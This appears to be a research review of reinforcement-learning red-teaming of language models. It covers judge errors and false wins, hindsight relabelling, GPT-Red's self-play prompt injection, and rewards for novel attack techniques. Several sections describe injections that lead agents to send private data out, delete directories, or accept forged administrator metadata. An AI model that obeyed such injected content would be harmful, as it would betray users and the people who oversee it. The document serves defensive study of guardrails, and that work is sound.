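In a driving simulator, a short rule can check which safety requirement a car violated. But a language model's response can break several rules at once, and a judge that accepts any violation may reward the attacker for a failure it was not asked to cause. Beutel and colleagues' attackers, for example, rarely met their assigned goals even when they drew harmful responses. A list of goals therefore improves coverage only if the attacker pursues its assigned goal and the judge rewards it only for meeting that goal.

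### A loop with four goals per round

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes how a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against guardrails for financial services. Guardrails are filters that check users' requests and a model's responses against a set of policies. In each of 50 rounds, a goal generator writes four goals with criteria for success, and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each, making 2,400 attacks in total. Depending on the goal, a language-model judge, a fixed rule or a classifier gives each result a compliance score c between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.25 counts as a break.

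An attack's reward is r = 1 − c. As in Tava's loop, the program standardises it within the group of attacks on the same goal, here with 0.1 added to the standard deviation:

A = (r − μ)/(σ + 0.1),

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. An attack that earns 0.3 on a hard goal with an average of 0.1 therefore has a positive advantage, even if attacks on an easier goal earn 0.9. This keeps easy goals from crowding out hard ones.

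It also amplifies the judge's mistakes on hard goals. Suppose 11 attacks on a hard goal earn 0 and the judge wrongly gives the twelfth a reward of 1. The mean is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the false win has an advantage of about 2.4. On a goal where six of the 12 attacks really succeed, each success has an advantage of only about 0.8, so the mistake gets about three times as much weight in training as each real success.

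The first goals are specific and give the attacker a lot of guidance. As it accumulates wins, less specific goals become available that give it more freedom in how to attack. If false wins count, the attacker may move on to these vaguer goals before it can reach the specific ones.

### Two kinds of false win

The bank's team uses "reward validity" to mean that a reward reflects a real guardrail failure rather than a fault in the testing process. "Goal integrity" means that the credited success matches the selected goal. Manual checks of early tests showed that rewards could overstate the number of real failures. For example, an offline guardrail may let everything through and look as if an attack has defeated it.

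One kind of false win occurred in a task where the attacker had to get a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. If the attacker leaves the information out, the detector correctly finds nothing, but the attack looks like a successful evasion and earns an invalid reward.

The other kind is a failure of goal integrity, in which the judge counts the wrong outcome as a success. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to obtain a chocolate-cake recipe, but the response gives someone's email address and phone number and no recipe. The response may be a serious privacy failure, but the attack has not reached its goal.

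The loop already had safeguards against both problems. It credited evasion only if a direct text match found the required information, and some judges could veto a win that came from an unrelated failure. But a direct match can reject a valid attack that disguises the information with unusual characters, and a language-model judge can still attribute a failure to the wrong goal, so the team tested other checks.

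### How accurate the checks were

For the personal-information task, the team compared three methods on 800 examples written by attackers and 1,200 adapted from a public collection. The first method converted the text to an image, transcribed the image and searched the transcript. The second used the large language model Opus 4.8, and the third used Jev, a commercial model built to make decisions rather than write text.

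| Method | Missed information that was present: attackers' examples | Accepted an example without it: attackers' examples | Missed information that was present: public examples | Accepted an example without it: public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe and search | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Opus and Jev were about equally accurate, but Jev's median time was 0.18 seconds and Opus's was 3.6 seconds.

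Checking whether a response broke the intended policy was harder. The team had recorded Opus's verdicts on past attacks, and first measured how often other models agreed with them. Laya, a small open model, agreed with Opus 52.7% of the time before training on its verdicts and 92.3% afterwards. Jev agreed 80.3% of the time. Laya's and Jev's rates are not directly comparable, because the published precision and recall imply that Opus reported breaks in about 21% of Laya's test cases and nearly 60% of Jev's. On Laya's cases, a judge that never reported a break would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time.

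A model can also agree with Opus by copying its mistakes. The team therefore collected 274 wins for which Opus's explanations suggested that it had credited the wrong failure. One author reviewed them and found that none of the attacks had reached its goal. Jev rejected 223 of these false wins, or 81%. Jev is stricter than Opus in general, but it rejected only about a third of all the breaks that Opus reported, so general strictness doesn't explain the result. The team did not test Laya on these cases.

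The authors caution that they deliberately selected 274 suspicious-looking cases, so the cases don't show how common off-target wins are. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the attacker's goal adherence. The cases also don't show whether Jev recognises real wins, since a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. All the tests used existing examples, and the team did not try a different judge during training, so we don't yet know whether better checks would produce an attacker that reaches more of its goals.

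False wins could also affect which goals come next. The program removes near-duplicate attacks, but nothing stops the generator from repeating goals, and the authors warn that it may return to one that earned off-target rewards. They suggest using rewards to keep a varied set of productive goals and avoid misleading ones, but have not tested this.

### Goals that change before the attack

A mismatch between the goal and its test can also hide successes. This may have happened in Padmakumar and colleagues' study, where every attack failed on the unseen goals that the prompt-writing step had altered. Across the six unseen goals, the attacker that did best on the validation tests averaged 29%, and the untrained model averaged 21%. If two of the six goals were impossible to satisfy, the averages for the other four would be about 44% and 31%, so the measured improvement would be too small.

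The attackers had to generalise from mostly non-technical training goals to technical ones. Most of the 15 training goals concerned insults, threats, sexual content and similar material, while the unseen goals included producing malware or code that imports nonexistent packages. Training did not necessarily make successful attacks more varied, but the more successful trained attackers tended to have more varied attacks.

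The detectors could also count the wrong outcome as a success. In an earlier experiment with single goals, the malware detector searched for patterns that indicate code. One of the published successes is hardly malware. It is a basic script for analysing network traffic, with a reminder to get permission. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they elicited was broader than the dangerous behaviour they had in mind.

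### Turning a miss into a success

An attack that misses its goal can still be useful, because it shows how to cause some other failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, OpenAI) introduced hindsight relabelling, a way to learn from such misses. The paper gives the example of a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right. After each attempt, the program stores the actions once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt actually reached, and the second copy counts as a success.

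The method needs a way to identify which goal an outcome satisfies, and a learning rule that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

A simple test shows how much relabelling can help when rewards are rare. An agent flips one bit at a time in a row of zeros and ones, and succeeds only when the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a match almost never happens by chance. A standard learning method solved the task with up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50.

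Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. The agent learned all three tasks with relabelling but none without it. A reward for novelty produced some progress, but only on sliding. The best results came from storing each step with four or eight extra goals that the robot reached later in the same attempt. With eight extra goals, only one ninth of the stored data concerns the original goals. With more than eight, performance fell because that share became too small.

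For example, suppose a red-teaming attacker makes 12 attempts to get a bank's assistant to approve a loan that breaks the rules. One attempt succeeds, and five instead make the assistant reveal a customer's phone number, which is another goal on the list. The other six do nothing.

| Use of the results | Successes recorded for the loan goal | Successes recorded for the phone-number goal |
|---|---|---|
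| Judge accepts any failure | 6 | 0 |
| Judge checks the assigned goal | 1 | 0 |
| Judge checks the assigned goal, and the program relabels misses | 1 | 5 |

With the first method, the attacker learns to seek phone numbers when its goal is a loan. With relabelling, it learns to use those five attacks when its goal is a phone number, and they still count as failures at the loan goal.

The bank's learning rule could not use the relabelled attacks directly because it compares attacks that the current attacker wrote for the same goal. A tester could instead train the attacker to imitate the relabelled attacks, or use the GFlowNet loss, which works with any text.

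### When relabelling favours easy failures

If the attacker can already obtain phone numbers reliably, it learns little from the five relabelled attacks. This could happen often, because misses are likely to cause whichever failures are easiest. Suppose a program relabels 50 misses, 49 that caused the easiest failure and one that caused a rare one. If it draws training examples at random, 98% of them will concern the easiest failure. If it first picks one of the two goals at random and then an attack for that goal, each goal gets half the examples.

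Balanced sampling can't help with a failure that has never happened, because there is no attack to relabel. Relabelling will therefore improve the attacker's performance only on failures it has already found, unless practice on one goal, such as obtaining phone numbers, also helps with another, such as improper loans. If the goal proposer learned to suggest the goals with the most relabelled successes, the attacker would practise on an even narrower range of failures.

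Relabelling text also introduces errors, because a model has to infer what each attempt achieved. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) measured these errors for software agents that carry out ordinary tasks. A language model read each failed attempt and wrote a task that the attempt had completed. When one model made and checked the labels, people judged 5.9% of the accepted labels wrong. Requiring a second, independently trained model to agree reduced the share to 2.9%.

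On new web tasks, a small agent trained on both successes and relabelled failures succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for one trained only on successes. Without the confidence filter, 15.0% of the labels were wrong and the success rate was 22.3%. The relabelled tasks covered 14 of 18 clusters of similar tasks, while the original successes covered 11. This suggests relabelling did more than repeat common tasks, but the 2,144 relabelled attempts also had more chances to reach a new cluster than the 500 successes.

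*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robot training. When a robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, the method relabels the attempt with what the robot did accomplish, so that learning from it helps with the original task. An attacker would benefit in the same way only if learning to cause one failure helped it cause others.

### Has red teaming tried it?

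No red-teaming experiment appears to have compared the same attacker with and without hindsight relabelling. The closest case is the grid attacker of Wang and colleagues. Their program stores each attack under the risk category and style that the judges detect, even if the attacker was aiming for a different cell. About half of the training steps use stored attacks, and for these the program first picks a cell, then an attack stored there. An attack that misses one cell can therefore become a training example for another, and easy failures can't fill the whole store.

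Wang and colleagues also used observed outcomes to label the example attacks for the first stage of training. Naming the cell at that stage increased coverage, which shows that labels assigned afterwards can teach an attacker to follow goals. But those examples had no assigned goals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling attacks that missed their goal. The test of separate stores doesn't isolate it either, because the attackers in that test did not receive a cell as input. A direct test would compare two goal-conditioned attackers, one that stores attacks under the requested cell and one that stores them under the observed cell.

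A driving simulator would be a good place for such a test. *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) trains a goal-conditioned attacker to create dangerous traffic situations. A goal might specify the distance between two cars and limits on one car's acceleration and steering. After each simulation, the program calculates which goal the scenario achieved and gives the result to the attacker, so relabeling the attempt with that goal would need no language-model judge. The paper mentions hindsight replay as a common aid to goal-conditioned learning, but its published algorithm stores each attempt only with the goal the attacker was given.

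## GPT-Red and the count of distinct prompt-injection techniques

An attacker can reach every goal on a list and still use the same method each time. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, pursues assigned goals on a far larger scale than earlier attackers. Each training scenario has its own goal and success test, which should prevent most off-target wins like those in OpenAI's 2024 experiment. It is less clear how many different techniques GPT-Red uses, and research on smaller attackers suggests that a high success rate is a poor guide to that number.

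### Self-play in a suite of scenarios

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker model, starting from the language model GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. Each attack takes place in a scenario where a defender model works on an ordinary task with access to files or tools. The scenario specifies what the attacker may change, such as the body of one email, and what it must achieve, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address or delete a directory.

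The attacker can try drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack counts. If that attack breaks the scenario's limits, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward for achieving the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Both models then learn from the result. The reward Wallace and colleagues describe has no term for variety. By contrast, Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 earns rewards for new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI*.

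The scenarios take the place of a goal proposer. Wallace and colleagues made most of them by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities, including web browsing, email, programming and computer use, so the list of goals can grow as the models learn new tasks. But GPT-Red does not choose its own goals, so it gets no practice at causing failures of a kind that no scenario includes.

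### What the success rates measure

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares the system with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. The goals and scenarios differed from those in training, and the target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

Training explains only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the extra training. It did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could try drafts first. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. Training seems to have extended the range of goals the attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios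 or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the conversation itself to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. Because the model had trained on attacks from the same source, this figure measures its resistance to GPT-Red better than its resistance to prompt injection in general.

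Results on indirect injections were much weaker when the test attacks differed more from the training attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept some datasets, all the agentic coding tasks and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks. These rates exaggerate the everyday risk because many of the attacks were chosen for having already worked on other models, and scoring errors can keep any model below 100%. They still show that a model can resist almost every direct injection and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

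### Evidence that GPT-Red's attacks vary

According to the announcement, stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find "stronger and more diverse attacks", but OpenAI reported no measure of diversity. The paper offers some indirect evidence. In early experiments with a single defender, self-play often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were also more prone to collapse. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders of different strengths, so that one attack would be unlikely to work on all of them.

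They checked whether this helped by training an early version against nine fixed defenders and trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. But adapting one technique to the quirks of nine models could produce the same result. Even if each defender required a different technique, the attacker might still have only one way to break any particular model, and a developer testing a single system cares about how many ways there are to break that system.

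Wallace and colleagues also inspected the attacks by eye and saw strong diversity, even within one scenario. Without a count, nobody can compare this diversity with that of another attacker or of GPT-Red before training.

A test on a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows why counting the goals reached is not enough. GPT-Red attacked the AI agent that runs the machine and achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item, to order a costly product and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The only technique that Wallace and colleagues describe for the live machine is false metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. If that technique served all three goals, a list of goals reached would show three failures even though the developer has only one weakness to repair.

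### More successes do not guarantee a better defence

*PIPETTE* tested whether a more successful attacker gives a developer better material for repairs. It compared two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, both trained with GRPO. Each attacked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 560 pairs of tasks, with one task from the user and the other hidden in material the model reads. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 385 pairs (68.75%) and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer did so on 187 pairs (33.39%) and produced 4,282.

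The team then retrained one copy of the Qwen model on each collection and tested the copies on 40 task pairs from another benchmark. They used three attack methods that had not been used in the retraining. One inserted ready-made injections that imitate chat formatting, and the other two could revise an attack about 250 times. The team reported the success rate of whichever method did best. Attacks succeeded on 19 of the 40 pairs against the copy retrained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the copy retrained on RL-Hammer's.

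The comparison was repeated with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and with retraining by imitating correct behaviour instead of by reinforcement learning. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE's own attacker, which is rewarded for new techniques.

| Model and retraining method | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
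| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but two of those differences are only one or two tests. The Llama rows are also a weak test because the two attackers had similar success rates on that model to begin with, 27.3% for PISmith and 25.2% for RL-Hammer. The remaining difference, 19 versus 11, is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points if the two sets of results are independent.

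A difference in general ability may explain some of the difference in resistance to hijacking. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% after training on PISmith's. An agent that gives up more often is also harder to hijack. The results are good evidence that more successes do not guarantee a better defence, but they don't establish that more successes make it worse.

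*Learning to Attack and Defend* found a similar weakness with jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. After the target was trained against an attacker that had settled on a few framings, the target's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard test, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of jailbreaks unlike the attacker's. The paper suggests the attacker's narrow range as a possible cause.

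### A reward for new techniques

RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety at the level of an attack's text. RL-Hammer can reward attacks that share few words with other attacks or whose embeddings are far from theirs. Its developers found that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards randomness in token choice but reduces that reward once its attacks begin to work, so the attacker has less incentive to explore just as it finds an attack it can repeat.

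*PIPETTE*'s reward depends on how an attack works. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the particular task. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The program then looks for a small set of basic vectors that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations, a method called sparse dictionary learning. If the explanations are the columns of a matrix X, the basic vectors are the columns of D, and Γ records how much of each basic vector goes into each explanation, the program minimises

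½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term measures the error in reproducing the explanations. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in Γ, which pushes the program to use only a few basic vectors for each explanation. Each basic vector then stands for a recurring technique, and one injection can combine several.

When the attacker writes a new injection, the program finds the known techniques that come closest to reproducing its explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those techniques account for the injection. The program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1 to give an explainability score, ES, and pays the attacker

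r = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with a rating of 5 earns nothing from this reward, because known techniques explain it completely. With a rating of 2, ES is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however strange it is, which avoids the harmless novelties that a curiosity bonus can encourage.

The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals. It adds explanations that the old dictionary could not account for and keeps the earlier ones, so the attacker cannot abandon a technique and later earn the reward for it again.

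Repeating a technique still earns the ordinary reward for success. As in Tava's loop, though, that reward has no effect when every attack on a task succeeds. The program standardises each reward separately, so the reward for new techniques has the most influence on tasks that the attacker has already mastered.

The comparison with PISmith on the Qwen model gives the best evidence that this helps. The two attackers hijacked the model on similar numbers of the 560 task pairs, 395 for PIPETTE and 385 for PISmith, but the model retrained on PIPETTE's attacks was hijacked in only 8 of the 40 tests, compared with 19 for the model retrained on PISmith's. The retrained models completed 59.8% and 60.8% of ordinary tasks, so lost ability does not explain the difference. However, PIPETTE's collection was about 16% larger, and the attackers differed in how they sampled attacks. In the same setup, PIPETTE's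 improvement over RL-Hammer was only three tests. PIPETTE's collection gave the best protection in all four setups, but these used the same 40 task pairs, so the results are not independent.

The team also tested coverage more directly by building a dictionary from each attacker's successes and measuring how well it explained the ready-made injections from the final test. On the Qwen model, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two rebuilds, even though its collection only grew and could not have lost a technique. The team suggests that frequent techniques crowded out rare ones when the program fitted the dictionary. The score is therefore not a count of techniques, because it also depends on their proportions. It also relies on a language model's ratings, which were part of the reward for PIPETTE's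 attacker.

### Narrower than at the start, but more varied than against a fixed target

GPT-Red's training relies on defenders that learn to keep the attacker changing its attacks, but smaller experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether this works. In Tava's replication of the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, attacks on the same request kept only 0.61–0.63 of their original spread, even though the defender was also learning. In two of the three runs, the spread first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling.

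*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that attacks become more varied when the target is also learning. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites seed prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. It wins if the defender gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request.

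Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the attacks by a list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed target used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, for an effective count of 1.9. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective count was 4.6. These figures fit the entropy formula for effective counts, which would give 1.9 if the first attacker had spread its remaining 13.7% evenly over six other tactics.

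Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Tava compared a trained attacker with the same attacker before training, while Liu and colleagues compared the technique counts of two trained attackers. Suppose an attacker begins with an effective count of 8 techniques, and training reduces it to 4.6 against a learning target (self-play) and to 1.9 against a fixed one. Tava's method would show that training reduced the count, and Liu and colleagues' would show an advantage for self-play.

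The measures differ too. Liu and colleagues found that the variety of wording and meaning stayed high during self-play, but they compared attacks on many seeds. Differences in subject between seeds can keep measured variety high even if the attacker has only one method for each seed.

The targets also put different amounts of pressure on the attackers to change their approach. Tava's target learned from at most 64 successful attacks in each round and fell behind. The attacker's typical success rate against the current target rose from about 4% early in training to 40% at the end, so attacks that worked mostly kept working. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, which put more pressure on it to change. This fits Tava's other experiment, where a learning target delayed the narrowing but made little difference by the end.

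However, self-play does not guarantee variety. Self-RedTeam's attacker normally writes a private plan before each attack. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, self-play produced less varied attacks than every other method they compared, including training against a fixed target. The early collapses in GPT-Red's self-play with one defender also suggest that self-play can fail to produce variety.

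### Counting techniques

Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven technique families, where the results are more mixed than those from the embeddings. Applying the entropy formula to the published shares gives an effective count of about 2.2 families before training, 3.8 in the first three updates and 3.0 in the last three. The pre-training figure comes from only 20 successes, so the early rise may be noise. By this measure, variety fell between the first and last three updates, but did not clearly end up below its pre-training level.

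The runs also differed more in technique than in embedding distance. At the end of the first run, one technique family accounted for 79% of successes, while in the third run, four families accounted for 17% to 32% each. The two runs lost nearly the same share of their embedding spread, but a developer would probably worry more about the first attacker's reliance on one family.

Technique counts also have a weakness, because they depend on how techniques are grouped. The family that grew most in Tava's experiment includes both fiction and thought experiments. If these were separate families, each with half of the combined successes, the effective count for the same attacks would rise from about 4.2 early in training to 4.7 late in training, instead of falling from 3.8 to 3.0. *AutoPI* notes that the field has no shared standard for when two techniques are different, so Self-RedTeam's 4.6 out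 of 35 tactics cannot be compared with Tava's 3.0 out of seven families.

### Repetition within a goal

An attacker given a fixed list of goals can still repeat a single technique, even when every success is genuine and on target. Suppose a tester has 20 goals, and the same five techniques work for each. An attacker that uses only one technique can reach all 20 goals but finds only 20 of the 100 working pairs of goal and technique. If the developer then trains the target to resist that technique, the attacker's success rate drops to zero, but the other 80 pairs still work. The repair would look complete in a test that counts only goals reached.

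A curriculum that drops a goal after its first success makes this worse, because the tester leaves the goal before it can look for a second technique. Training could instead keep the goal and stop rewarding the technique that worked. Wang and colleagues' grid does something similar by making an attack style part of each goal, but it covers only the styles on its list. PIPETTE's reward needs no predefined list, but a language model has to judge what is new. With either approach, the tester should record the goal and technique for each success, and keep some techniques out of the target's retraining to see whether the repair extends to them.
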